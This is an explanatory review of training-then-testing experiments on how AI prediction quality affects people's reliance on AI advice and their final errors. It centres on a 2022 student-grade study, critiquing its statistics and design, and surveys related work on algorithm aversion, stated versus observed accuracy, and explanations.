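# How the Quality of an AI's Predictions Shapes Trust and Final Errors in Training-Then-Testing Experiments

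## What a training-then-testing experiment measures

A training-then-testing experiment is a method for studying how people use the predictions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In the training phase, participants answer a series of cases and, after each answer, see the true answer and the AI's prediction, so they learn how good the AI is. In the testing phase, they answer each new case twice, once alone (the first response) and once after seeing the AI's prediction (the final response). The experimenter can give one group a more accurate AI than another and compare what the groups do. For example, in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022), participants used facts such as students' absences and their parents' jobs to predict how Portuguese students had done on a final test.

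### Why people meet the AI before the test

People who have never seen an AI at work must decide whether to follow it based on their general ideas about computers or on the instructions they were given. Some experimenters rely on instructions. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* and found two that gave participants the system's accuracy as a percentage and four that only described the system as reliable or suitably expert. Stating a figure is quick and gives every participant the same information. Outside the laboratory, though, people mostly learn how good a tool is by using it repeatedly, and a training phase compresses that process into a few dozen trials.

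Training also lets participants practice before the test. Few have ever predicted a stranger's grade, and if they were still improving during the test, researchers could not tell whether participants' errors shrank because of the AI or because of practice. Shafti and colleagues use their training phase both to familiarize participants with the task and to give them an expectation about the AI's performance before the test.

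Participants in a training trial need to learn the true answer, because seeing only the AI's prediction tells them where the AI disagrees with them but not who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who conversed with AI advisers came to rely more on accurate advisers than on inaccurate ones only if they got feedback on the correct answers. Many experiments give participants feedback only on their own performance. That can be enough for yes-or-no questions, because a participant who rejected the AI's advice and was wrong can infer that the advice was right. The inference fails for grades, because two different numbers can both be wrong, so the experimenter has to show the true grade and the AI's prediction side by side.

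### One case, answered twice

Suppose a student's true grade is 13 on the Portuguese scale from 0 to 20, and the AI predicts 14. If this student comes up in training, the participant reads the student's details, predicts 8, and then sees the true grade and the AI's prediction. The participant cannot revise their prediction, but seeing that they missed by 5 and the AI by 1 gives them a little evidence about the AI and about their own skill.

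Now suppose the same student comes up in testing instead. The participant again enters 8. This time the screen shows the AI's prediction of 14 but not the true grade, and the participant may change their answer. Suppose they change it to 11. The experimenter, who knows the true grade, can measure four quantities.

| Quantity | Distance between | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First error | first response (8) and true grade (13) | 5 |
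| Gap | first response (8) and AI's prediction (14) | 6 |
| Response shift | first response (8) and final response (11) | 3 |
| Final error | final response (11) and true grade (13) | 2 |

The participant moved halfway from their first answer to the AI's, which reduced their error from 5 to 2. The fraction of the gap they closed, here one half, is called the weight on the AI. Adopting the AI's answer would have reduced the error to 1.

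A shift can also increase the error. If the true grade had been 7, the same move from 8 to 11 would have raised the error from 1 to 4, and the response shift would still have been 3. The participant would have seen no sign of this on the screen. An experimenter who records only the shift can tell how much the AI influenced the participant, but not whether the influence helped.

The first response gives the experimenter a baseline for every person on every case. Without it, an experimenter who saw a final answer of 11 could not tell whether the AI had moved the participant up from 8 or the participant would have said 11 anyway. A comparison group that never sees the AI could supply an average unaided answer, but people's guesses about the same student differ a good deal, so the average would not show what a particular participant would have said.

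Vereschak and colleagues point out that people rarely receive a recommendation after they have already made up their minds, as they do in the before-and-after format. Of the 65 quantitative studies in their survey, 14 used this format, while in the seven papers that tested working prototypes the recommendation appeared at once. Committing to a number first may change how people treat the AI's prediction. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), judges who already hold an opinion gain accuracy from consulting others, but less than they could, because they fail to make full use of what the others know. The response shift may therefore understate how far the same AI would move someone who had not yet answered.

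### Error over many cases

AI quality is how close an AI's predictions come to the true answers over many cases. A single case is a poor guide to it, because even a bad AI is sometimes accurate. Researchers therefore need a typical error, which they commonly compute in one of two ways.

The absolute error on a case is the distance between an answer and the truth, and the mean absolute error is the average of these distances. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error. If an AI misses three students' grades by 1, 2 and 6, its mean absolute error is (1 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 3, and its RMSE is √((1 + 4 + 36) / 3), or about 3.7. An AI that misses all three grades by exactly 3 has the same mean absolute error, but its RMSE is only 3. Squaring gives the miss of 6 extra weight, so RMSE penalises an AI that is usually close but occasionally far off.

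Shafti and colleagues report their AIs' quality as RMSE and their participants' errors as absolute errors. Comparing the two numbers directly makes the AI look worse than it is, because RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error on the same cases. If an AI's RMSE equals a person's mean absolute error on those cases, the AI is at least as accurate as the person.

### Trust and reliance

Strictly speaking, the response shift measures reliance, which is how participants use the AI's prediction. Shafti and colleagues present it as a measure of trust, but trust is a participant's expectation that the AI will be right.

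Vereschak and colleagues distinguish trust from compliance with a medical example. A patient may trust a doctor but decline a treatment because it costs too much, or doubt the doctor but comply because no alternative exists. Vereschak and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that requires a person to have something at stake and to expect things to go well. Only 22 of the 83 papers they surveyed defined trust, and those used 11 different definitions.

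The grade task has its own versions of the two patients. A participant may move from 8 to 11 out of faith in the AI, or because 8 was a wild guess and any second number was welcome. Another participant may think highly of the AI and barely move, since the AI's prediction happened to land next to their first response. Vereschak and colleagues accordingly ask researchers to speak of "trust-related" behavioural measures. (They also use "compliance" for following a recommendation and keep "reliance" for asking for one, but many authors use reliance for both.)

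Behaviour reveals trust only in part, so many researchers use questionnaires to ask people about the attitude itself. Shafti and colleagues object that ratings depend on how participants see themselves and on which answer they think will look good, and that one person's 4 out of 5 may not match another's. Questionnaires also vary between studies. Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different ones in 32 papers, and 19 of those papers used an altered version of the original, for instance with questions reworded or dropped. Physiological signals such as gaze or skin conductance avoid self-description, but they require special equipment and can be hard to interpret. Some experimenters record only whether a participant followed the AI. That works for a diagnosis, but it discards most of the information when the prediction is a grade, because a participant who first guesses 8 and then sees the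 AI's 14 can settle anywhere in between.

Shafti and colleagues also wanted a number that a machine-learning system could use to adjust how it presents its advice. They saw the danger that a system that optimises itself to win trust may be trusted more than it deserves.

### From human advice to algorithms

Psychologists used the two-response trial before it was applied to AI. They call it the judge-advisor system and commonly cite Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, as its source. A "judge" answers a question, receives an advisor's opinion and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used the procedure to study advice from panels of AIs. They call it a classic framework that human-AI researchers have widely adopted.

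Yaniv (2004) used it with human advice in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. In the first of three studies, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw each question again with their own estimate and another student's. In a sample item about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the two estimates miss by 36 and 39 years in opposite directions, and their midpoint would miss by less than two. Few students moved as far as the midpoint. On average, they moved 27% of the way towards the advice, although the advisors were about as accurate as they were. This still cut their mean absolute error from 56.2 to 44.8 years.

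Psychologists call this habit of underweighting other people's opinions egocentric discounting. Yaniv argues that it happens because people can recall the reasons behind their own answer but have no access to the advisor's. People seem likely to discount an AI's prediction for the same reason if the AI gives only a number.

Yaniv's students never learned the correct dates, and the advisor changed from one question to the next, so no advisor could earn a reputation. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) had studied reputation directly in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* and found that people form a view of an advisor quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. If people judge AIs the same way, a few bad predictions during training could outweigh a larger number of good ones.

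In the first experiment of *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 participants forecast how well business-school students had done, using data from the students' applications. One group began by watching a statistical model make 15 forecasts, each followed by the true outcome. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw only their own results, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new cases. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even though it was more accurate. In the group that saw both sets of results, the model missed by about 23 percentile points on average and the participants by about 27. In a later task, ranking American states by airline passengers, the model made roughly half the error that people did,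 but participants who had seen it perform were still less likely to choose it. Judging by their confidence ratings, this was probably because they lost confidence in the model after watching it err. Watching a human err, usually by more, mostly didn't reduce their confidence in the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. In six experiments, on tasks that included estimating from a picture and forecasting the popularity of songs, lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, whose accuracy suffered as a result.

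These results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had participants choose between the model and their own judgement, and Logg and colleagues also found less enthusiasm for algorithms in that comparison. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because in one of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies participants chose between the model and another person, and seeing the model perform still made them less willing to bet on it. The task matters as well. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes how researchers pooled 163 studies to test whether people's preferences depend on how capable they think the AI is and on whether they want personal treatment.

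Neither line of work isolates the effect of AI quality. Dietvorst and colleagues gave everyone in a given task the same model and varied only whether participants had watched it perform. Their participants also had to make an all-or-nothing choice, so the experiments could not capture partial reliance on the model. Logg and colleagues varied the supposed source of the advice. To measure the effect of quality, an experimenter has to let different people experience better and worse AIs, then record, case by case, how far each person moves toward the AI's prediction and what final prediction they make.

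The experiment measures whether a better AI shifts people's responses more, whether it leaves them with smaller final errors, and who shifts most. Shafti and colleagues had reason to expect a better AI to cause larger shifts, because research on perception shows that people who combine two sources of information lean towards the more reliable one. However, egocentric discounting and a low tolerance for machine errors could both weaken this effect. Better predictions reduce final errors only if people move towards them, and they help most when people's first responses were far off. In Yaniv's study, students who knew less moved further towards their advisors' answers. The same pattern would be desirable with AI, provided that the AI is more accurate than the people it advises.

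## The 2022 response shift experiment and its results

Shafti and colleagues based their task on real school records from Cortez and Silva's *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* (2008). The records, 395 for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese, combine mark sheets from two Portuguese state schools with a questionnaire about the students' homes, study habits and social lives. Each record contains three grades from the same school year. Because the first two closely predict the last, Shafti and colleagues removed them, leaving 30 facts about each student, such as past failures, travel time and weekend drinking. According to *Student Performance* (2014), the dataset's page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, predicting the final grade without the earlier two is harder but much more useful.

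Cortez and Silva's best models were much less accurate without the two earlier grades. With both grades, they reached an RMSE of 1.32 for Portuguese and 1.75 for mathematics. Without them, the RMSE was 2.67 and 3.90. Predicting the average grade for every student would have given an RMSE of 3.23 and 4.59, so the 30 facts help, but not much.

### A good AI and a poor one

Shafti and colleagues trained two small neural networks with the same structure on these records, varying only the learning rate, which sets how far a network adjusts itself after each batch of examples. A rate of 0.003 produced the good AI, with an RMSE of 2.90, and a rate of 0.00065 produced the poor AI, with an RMSE of 4.1. The researchers could have made the poor AI worse, but its predictions would no longer have looked like plausible grades.

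The researchers do not specify which subject's grades they used. They probably used Portuguese grades, since an RMSE of 2.90 in mathematics would be far better than anything Cortez and Silva achieved without the earlier grades. If so, the good AI was only modestly better than always predicting the average grade, and the poor AI was clearly worse than that. The screen reminded participants of the average, and someone who gave that answer every time would probably have made smaller errors than the poor AI.

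Some participants also saw an explanation of each prediction, which Shafti and colleagues produced with LIME. This widely used method makes many small changes to a student's record, measures how the network's prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The explanation was a chart of the facts that raised or lowered the predicted grade most.

LIME has no built-in score for how good an explanation is, so Shafti and colleagues called an explanation good if it came from the network that had made the prediction and poor if it came from the other network. A participant who had the poor AI and a poor explanation therefore saw a chart of what drove the better network's prediction. They do not report how much the two networks' charts differed. Both networks had learned from the same data, so the charts may have been very similar for some students.

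### Twelve branches

The experiment had 12 versions, or branches. Participants had either the good or the poor AI, saw good, poor or no explanations in testing, and either did or did not see explanations in training. Explanations in training were of the same kind as in testing, except that participants who would see none in testing saw good ones in training, if they saw any. About half of the "no explanation" participants had therefore lost good explanations after 30 trials, while the rest had never had any.

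Shafti and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They report results for 167 people, nearly three quarters of them men, with an average age of 36. The session took about an hour and began with questions about age, gender, education and attitudes to AI, followed by 30 training trials. During training, participants saw the usual feedback, their score on each trial and, in some branches, an explanation of the AI's prediction.

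After one practice trial, participants began 30 test trials. In each, they set a slider to the grade they expected, ticked the facts they had used, and chose a confidence range around their prediction. If they were correct, a wider range earned a lower score and therefore a smaller cash bonus, which gave them a reason not to exaggerate their uncertainty. They then saw the AI's prediction, with an explanation in some branches, and gave their final response.

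Participants did not see the true grades, but they saw their total score after every second trial. If they watched it closely, they could get a rough idea of how well they had done on the last two.

### Errors and shifts

Participants did not measurably improve at the task during training. Shafti and colleagues compared errors in the first 5, 10 and 15 trials with errors in the last 5, 10 and 15, and found no significant difference in any of the three comparisons. Practice is therefore unlikely to explain the testing results. However, Shafti and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, which is designed for two separate groups, and here the same people produced both sets of errors. Comparing each person's later trials with their own earlier ones would have been more likely to detect a small improvement.

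For the testing phase, Shafti and colleagues calculated the mean error and mean absolute shift across participants in each condition, separately for each student whose grade participants predicted. They then compared conditions student by student, using paired t-tests with a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when researchers run several.

With the good AI, participants' final responses had significantly smaller errors than their first responses (p < 0.01). With the poor AI, the reduction was not significant. The good AI also caused larger response shifts than the poor AI (p < 0.05). Participants shifted more when their first response had a larger error (correlation 0.31, p < 0.001), though this correlation has more than one possible cause.

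Shafti and colleagues conclude that people base their trust on evidence of expertise. Under this interpretation, participants learned during training how good their AI was, followed the better AI more, and relied on it most when they were doing badly themselves.

The reduction in error with the good AI is the most secure of these results. The same people gave both answers, so differences in their skill largely cancel out, and moving part of the way towards a usually more accurate prediction should help. The contrast with the poor AI is less secure. The reduction was significant with the good AI but not with the poor one, which does not establish that the two reductions differ, and Shafti and colleagues report no test of that difference. They also show the average errors and shifts only as bars in charts, alongside p-values, so it is hard to judge how much the good AI helped.

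### Thirty students and 167 people

The finding that the good AI caused larger shifts rests on a comparison between different groups of people. If one group happens to contain more people who readily change their minds, its average shift will be larger for nearly every student. A test that compares these averages student by student will then count 30 differences in the same direction as 30 separate pieces of evidence, even though they all result from the same chance difference in who was recruited.

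A hypothetical example shows how serious this can be. Suppose two groups of 28 people use the same AI under conditions that don't affect their behaviour, and people's habitual shifts vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 grade points. By chance alone, the two group averages will typically differ by about 1.5 × √(1/28 + 1/28), or 0.4 points. If each person's shifts also vary from student to student with a standard deviation of 2 points, the paired test will estimate the uncertainty in the difference at only 2 × √(1/28 + 1/28) / √30, or about 0.1 points. That is a quarter of the actual uncertainty, so the test will often find an effect where none exists. Recruiting more people would not fix this, because the chance difference and the estimated uncertainty would shrink in the same proportion. The Bonferroni correction would not fix it either, because it adjusts for the number of tests and not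 for the variation between people that each test leaves out.

Experimental psychologists have known about this kind of error for decades. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain that a test on item averages controls for differences between items but not between people, and that a test on each person's average has the opposite weakness. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that analyses that ignore either source of variation are substantially biased. Averaging can also make an effect look larger. According to *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, the standardised effect size in an analysis of item averages depends on how many participants the researcher averaged over.

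Barr and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model, which accounts for both sources of variation at once. For the grade experiment, the model would include a habitual shift for each participant, and both the typical size of the shift and the difference between the two AIs could vary from student to student. More recent experimenters use such models. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), for example, includes separate baselines for participants and for items in its analyses. Shafti and colleagues recorded every response, so they could reanalyse their data in the same way. They might well still find a larger shift with the good AI, but a p-value just under 0.05 from a test that leaves out differences between people is weak support for it.

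The groups were also small. If the 167 participants were spread evenly, each branch had about 14 people, each combination of AI and explanation had about 28, and each AI had about 84. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) calculates that 130 people per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 standard deviations between two groups. By the same arithmetic, 84 per group are enough to detect a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and 28 per group are enough only for one of about 0.76. Collecting thirty answers from each person makes that person's average more reliable but doesn't increase the number of people. Perhaps because the groups were so small, Shafti and colleagues report results for the six combinations of AI and test-phase explanation and never say whether explanations during training made a difference.

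Shafti and colleagues released the results as a working paper in February 2022, while they were still recruiting participants, and did not give a planned sample size. Without one, researchers can stop or publish when the results look good, which makes false positives more likely even if nobody intends it. By contrast, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 228 physicians, for which a panel of experts scored every possible treatment before recruitment began.

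Dropouts are another possible source of bias. The server kept data only from people who finished the session, and Shafti and colleagues do not report how many quit. An hour with an unhelpful AI may have led more people, or different kinds of people, to quit than an hour with a helpful one.

### What participants believed about their AI

The conclusion about evidence of expertise assumes that, by the end of training, participants with the good AI thought their AI was more accurate than participants with the poor AI thought theirs was. Shafti and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI before training, in general and in medicine and education, but they did not ask afterwards how accurate this particular AI had seemed. A single question at the end of training would have helped, such as how many grade points the AI usually missed by, or how often it had come closer than the participant.

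Other explanations remain possible. Participants may have learned little in training and judged each prediction as it appeared, rejecting the poor AI's grades when they looked odd for that student. The poor AI's predictions may also have been closer to people's first responses, so people had less room to move toward them. Shafti and colleagues describe their measure as capturing learned trust in a "steady state", but they did not test whether trust had settled by the end of training. They also did not include a group that skipped training, which would have shown whether 30 trials of experience changed how people used the AI at all. They list the effect of training as a question for later work.

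### Explanations in the results and in the discussion

Shafti and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how explanations change an AI's influence, but their results and discussion are inconsistent on this point. The table gives the results for final error and response shift.

| AI | Explanations compared | Final error | Response shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good and none | Lower with good (p < 0.05) | Larger with none (p < 0.05) |
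| Good | Good and poor | Lower with good (p < 0.01) | No significant difference |
| Good | Poor and none | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Poor | Good and none | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Poor | Good and poor | Lower with good (p < 0.01) | Larger with good (p < 0.0001) |
| Poor | Poor and none | No significant difference | Larger with none (p < 0.0001) |

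Four of the rows compare having an explanation with having none. Participants with an explanation shifted significantly less in two of them, and the other two show no significant difference. Yet Shafti and colleagues write in their discussion that the presence of an explanation, whatever its quality, was "a bonus on the response shift". They infer that explanations reassured people who did not examine them closely. That may be true of people in general, but it does not follow from these results, which suggest, if anything, that explanations reduced the shift.

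The results section gives a different interpretation. With the good AI, people who had good explanations moved less towards its predictions and still ended with smaller errors, so perhaps the explanations helped them judge when to move. For instance, a participant might see that a low prediction rested mostly on a long journey to school and decide not to follow it fully.

A chance difference between two groups of about 28 people could also explain why the group with good explanations had smaller final errors and smaller shifts. The comparisons between explanation conditions use only final errors and don't account for how accurate each group was before it saw the AI. If the group with good explanations happened to contain better predictors, its final errors would be smaller for that reason. Its shifts would probably be smaller too, since people whose first responses were more accurate tended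 to move less. Comparing how much each group improved from first to final response would help to rule this out.

The version in the discussion has nevertheless been influential. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), which shares a senior author with the 2022 study, cites it as having found a greater shift when people received an explanation. The 2023 experiment itself found no such effect. In it, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour from the dose doctors chose for the same patients without help, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85. The shift in the vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation.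 The doctors' ratings of how useful they found the explanations were also unrelated to how closely they followed the explained suggestions.

Other evidence supports the discussion's claim that people often fail to check explanations. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a simulated ward and successfully tracked the gaze of 19. Those 19 looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look at the explanations significantly more often. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people believed long, plausible-sounding written explanations without checking whether they were accurate or logical. Fluent prose may well be more persuasive than a LIME chart, so explanations could have increased reliance in those studies even if they did not in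 the grade task.

The larger question is whether explanations help people tell good predictions from bad ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from no improvement to 33%. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

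## Setting the AI's quality and what people do at each level

Ideally, the good and poor AIs in an experiment would differ only in quality. This is hard to arrange because AIs with the same typical error can behave very differently. Suppose students' grades have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. One AI predicts the same grade for every student, 2.5 points below the average. Another takes each true grade and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Both have an RMSE of about 4.1, but the first AI's predictions never vary, while the second's vary more than the grades themselves, with a standard deviation of about 5.2. Participants would soon notice the first AI's constant prediction and might stop looking at it, but they would find the second AI harder to judge.

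### Ways to make a good and a poor AI

Experimenters can train one model badly, as Shafti and colleagues did by changing a network's learning rate. Because the poor AI is a real model, most of its predictions look reasonable. It also uses the same facts as the participants, so it tends to be wrong about the same students, such as one with a promising record who failed. But the experimenter doesn't choose what kind of mistakes the model makes. One badly trained network may predict nearly the same grade for everyone and another may be erratic, and participants may react to these patterns rather than to the size of the errors.

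Another option is to keep the same model and select the cases. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 identified the genuine contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts. To create a poor advisor with 20% accuracy, the researchers combined one transcript that GPT-4 had got right with four that it had got wrong. Other mixtures produced advisors with 40% and 60% accuracy.

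All of this advice came from a real model, but the three sets of cases were not equally hard. Before seeing any advice, participants did better than chance on the transcripts for the two better advisors and worse than chance on those for the poor one. Cases that a model gets wrong may often be hard for people too, though with only five transcripts per advisor, the difference could also be luck. Having more trouble on their own could have made participants with the poor advisor more willing to take advice.

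Scripting the errors lets the experimenter control exactly how many there are and where they fall. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Where the failures fall determines how far the AI's mistakes overlap with people's own. At the same error rate, an AI that fails on easy cases could complement people better than one that fails on hard cases, because people can handle the easy cases themselves but tend to get the hard ones wrong.

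For numerical predictions, the experimenter can also add random noise to the true answers to produce any level of quality. The main problem is that some of the predictions would be implausible. With noise of 4.1 points, nearly a quarter of the predictions for a student whose true grade is 17 would exceed the maximum of 20. Capping them at 20 would make the AI more accurate for strong students than for average ones. The noise is also unrelated to anything in a student's record, so the AI's errors don't overlap with the participant's. That makes the AI more useful as a second opinion than a trained model with the same RMSE, so people's reliance on it may not carry over to real models.

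With all these methods, as in the grade experiment, if the poor AI remains poor during testing, participants may be reacting to the test predictions themselves and not to what they learned in training. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, avoided this in one experiment by varying the model's accuracy in the first half and giving everyone identical predictions in the second. Any difference in reliance in the second half must then come from what people learned in the first. However, this design can't measure how much a better AI reduces final errors, because all the AIs are equally good in the test.

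### Quality relative to the user's own

An accuracy of 60% is low in Yin and colleagues' experiments, where guesses on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time, but high in the game-show experiment, where a guess among three contestants is right only a third of the time. The most important comparison, though, is between the AI and the person using it.

For numerical predictions, this comparison gives a best weight on the AI. Let h be the person's RMSE and a the AI's. If neither tends to err in one direction and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the person's squared error is

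w = h² / (h² + a²).

A person with an RMSE of 4 should put a weight of about 0.66 on an AI with an RMSE of 2.9, and 0.49 on one with an RMSE of 4.1. The second AI is slightly worse than the person but should still get almost half the weight, because independent errors partly cancel when the two predictions are averaged. A more skilled person, with an RMSE of 2, should give the better AI a weight of only 0.32.

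When the errors overlap, with a correlation of r, the best weight becomes

w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha).

With a correlation of 0.5, the person with an RMSE of 4 should give the two AIs weights of about 0.80 and 0.48. Less of the error cancels, so following the better source matters more. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the economist Alex Moehring said that people fail to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's. He suggested training AIs to focus on information that people are not already using.

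On yes-or-no questions, a person can only keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Suppose the person is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 73% of cases, so a person who can't tell which cases those are should switch every time. If the AI's accuracy were 55%, it would be right in only 45% of disagreements, and the person should never switch. The best policy therefore jumps from never switching to always switching once the AI becomes more accurate than the person, whereas for grades the best weight to give the AI's prediction changes gradually.

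An experiment with only two levels of AI quality can't show the shape of the relationship between quality and reliance. Suppose participants put a weight of 0.3 on an AI with an RMSE of 4.1 and 0.5 on one with an RMSE of 2.9. Reliance might rise steadily between the two, or jump when the AI starts to outperform the participants. It might also level off before 2.9, in which case participants wouldn't rely more on an even better AI. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter needs several levels, with some on each side of the participants' own accuracy.

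### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to predict whether real speed daters had wanted to see their dates again. Participants answered each case before seeing a model's prediction and again afterward. After 20 of the 40 cases, a screen showed them how often they and the model had been right so far. They never learned the answers to individual cases, so the "observed accuracy", as Yin and colleagues call it, was also a figure on a screen, though it described cases they had just completed.

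In the first experiment, 1,994 people read instructions that gave the model's accuracy on earlier data as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. Before the feedback screen, people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the rest. There was little sign of a difference between 60%, 70% and no figure, so the effect looks more like a step than a steady rise. Comparing only 60% with 90% would have revealed the effect without showing which of these patterns it followed.

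The feedback screen then showed everyone that the model had been right 80% of the time. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching before this feedback and 1.4% afterwards. However, twenty cases are weak evidence of long-run accuracy. A model with 90% long-run accuracy will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so people who believed the stated figure had little reason to abandon it.

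They had much better reason to do so in part of the second experiment, which had 757 participants. When the model got only 55% of the first 20 cases right, people who had read that its accuracy was 90% no longer followed it significantly more than people who had read 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 sets of 20 cases. When the model got all 20 right, the stated accuracy still affected how much people followed it.

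The third experiment varied the accuracy people observed, with the model getting 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. All 1,042 participants then saw identical predictions for the other 20. People who had seen a more accurate model switched more often, whether the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. This is stronger evidence that experience with a better AI increases reliance than the 2022 grade experiment provided, because the groups were much larger and the test predictions were the same for everyone.

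Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found the same with 1,224 people and four trained models. Raising observed accuracy from 55% to 95% increased later switching by 0.75 standard deviations, while raising stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased it by 0.19. Per percentage point, observed accuracy had about three times the effect of stated accuracy. Rechkemmer and Yin chose extreme levels to get clear effects, and they warn that their results don't show how people would respond to an AI of middling quality.

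People also seem to compare the AI with themselves. In Yin and colleagues' first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the feedback in every group, including people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model, so nearly everyone learned that it had done better than they had. This may have mattered more than whether the model reached its stated accuracy. But every participant saw the feedback, so agreement might have risen with practice anyway. In the second experiment, however, among people who had read 90% and then saw 55%, even those who had done worse than the model did not follow it significantly more.

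### Quality that people have to guess

AI quality can influence reliance only if people have some evidence of it. Bhattacharya and colleagues told only some participants how accurate their AI advisor was. Each participant judged five transcripts, then saw the AI's choices and could keep their own answer or adopt the AI's.

With the 60% advisor, participants' accuracy improved by a similar amount whether or not they knew the figure. With the 20% advisor, participants who didn't know the figure were less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew it relied on the advisor less and didn't lose accuracy. The 40% advisor didn't significantly change accuracy in either condition. Both groups judged the same transcripts, so the transcripts' unequal difficulty doesn't undermine the comparison between participants who knew the figure and those who didn't.

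Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked participants how accurate they expected the AI to be. The good advisor roughly met their expectations and the other two fell short, which explains why disclosure reduced reliance only on the weaker advisors. People who start with high expectations may therefore learn little from training with a good AI and a lot from training with a poor one. If so, a difference in reliance between the two groups may mostly reflect how much trust people lost in the poor AI.

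*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment closer to the grade task, in which people estimated the jail terms in 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI of high or low accuracy. People trusted the accurate AI significantly more. Over the 20 cases, their reliance on it did not decline, and their reported trust in it increased. Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion might suggest otherwise, since even an accurate AI makes some errors that people can react to. Explanations written in a human-like way increased trust only when the AI was accurate. A 2024 follow-up, *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr and colleagues), also considered how people's earlier interactions with the AI affected their later trust and reliance.

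### Whether reliance rises enough

People who have evidence of an AI's quality quite consistently rely more on better AIs, across yes-or-no predictions, jail terms and diagrams. But their reliance often seems to increase less than the difference in quality warrants. The diagram experiment tests this most directly, because its participants put a price on using the AI.

After watching the ten demonstrations, the 577 participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the chance is worth to the bidder. That value is 50 cents times the success rate in the demonstrations for someone who expects the tool to keep succeeding at that rate and doesn't mind risk.

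| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Bid matching the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The value of the tool fell by 20 cents from the first row to the last, but bids fell by only 6. Caution about a small sample explains some of this difference, but a person who started out thinking every success rate was equally likely would still have lowered their bids by 17 cents, from about 42 to 33 to 25. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, and may have doubted that these would work as well as the ones in the demonstrations. But if they expected to succeed only 60% as often as the demonstrations did, their bids should have fallen from 27 cents to 15, twice the drop that Anthis and colleagues found.

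Bids depended little on which diagrams the tool had failed on. They averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not significant. Participants therefore responded weakly to the number of errors and much less to how foolish the errors looked.

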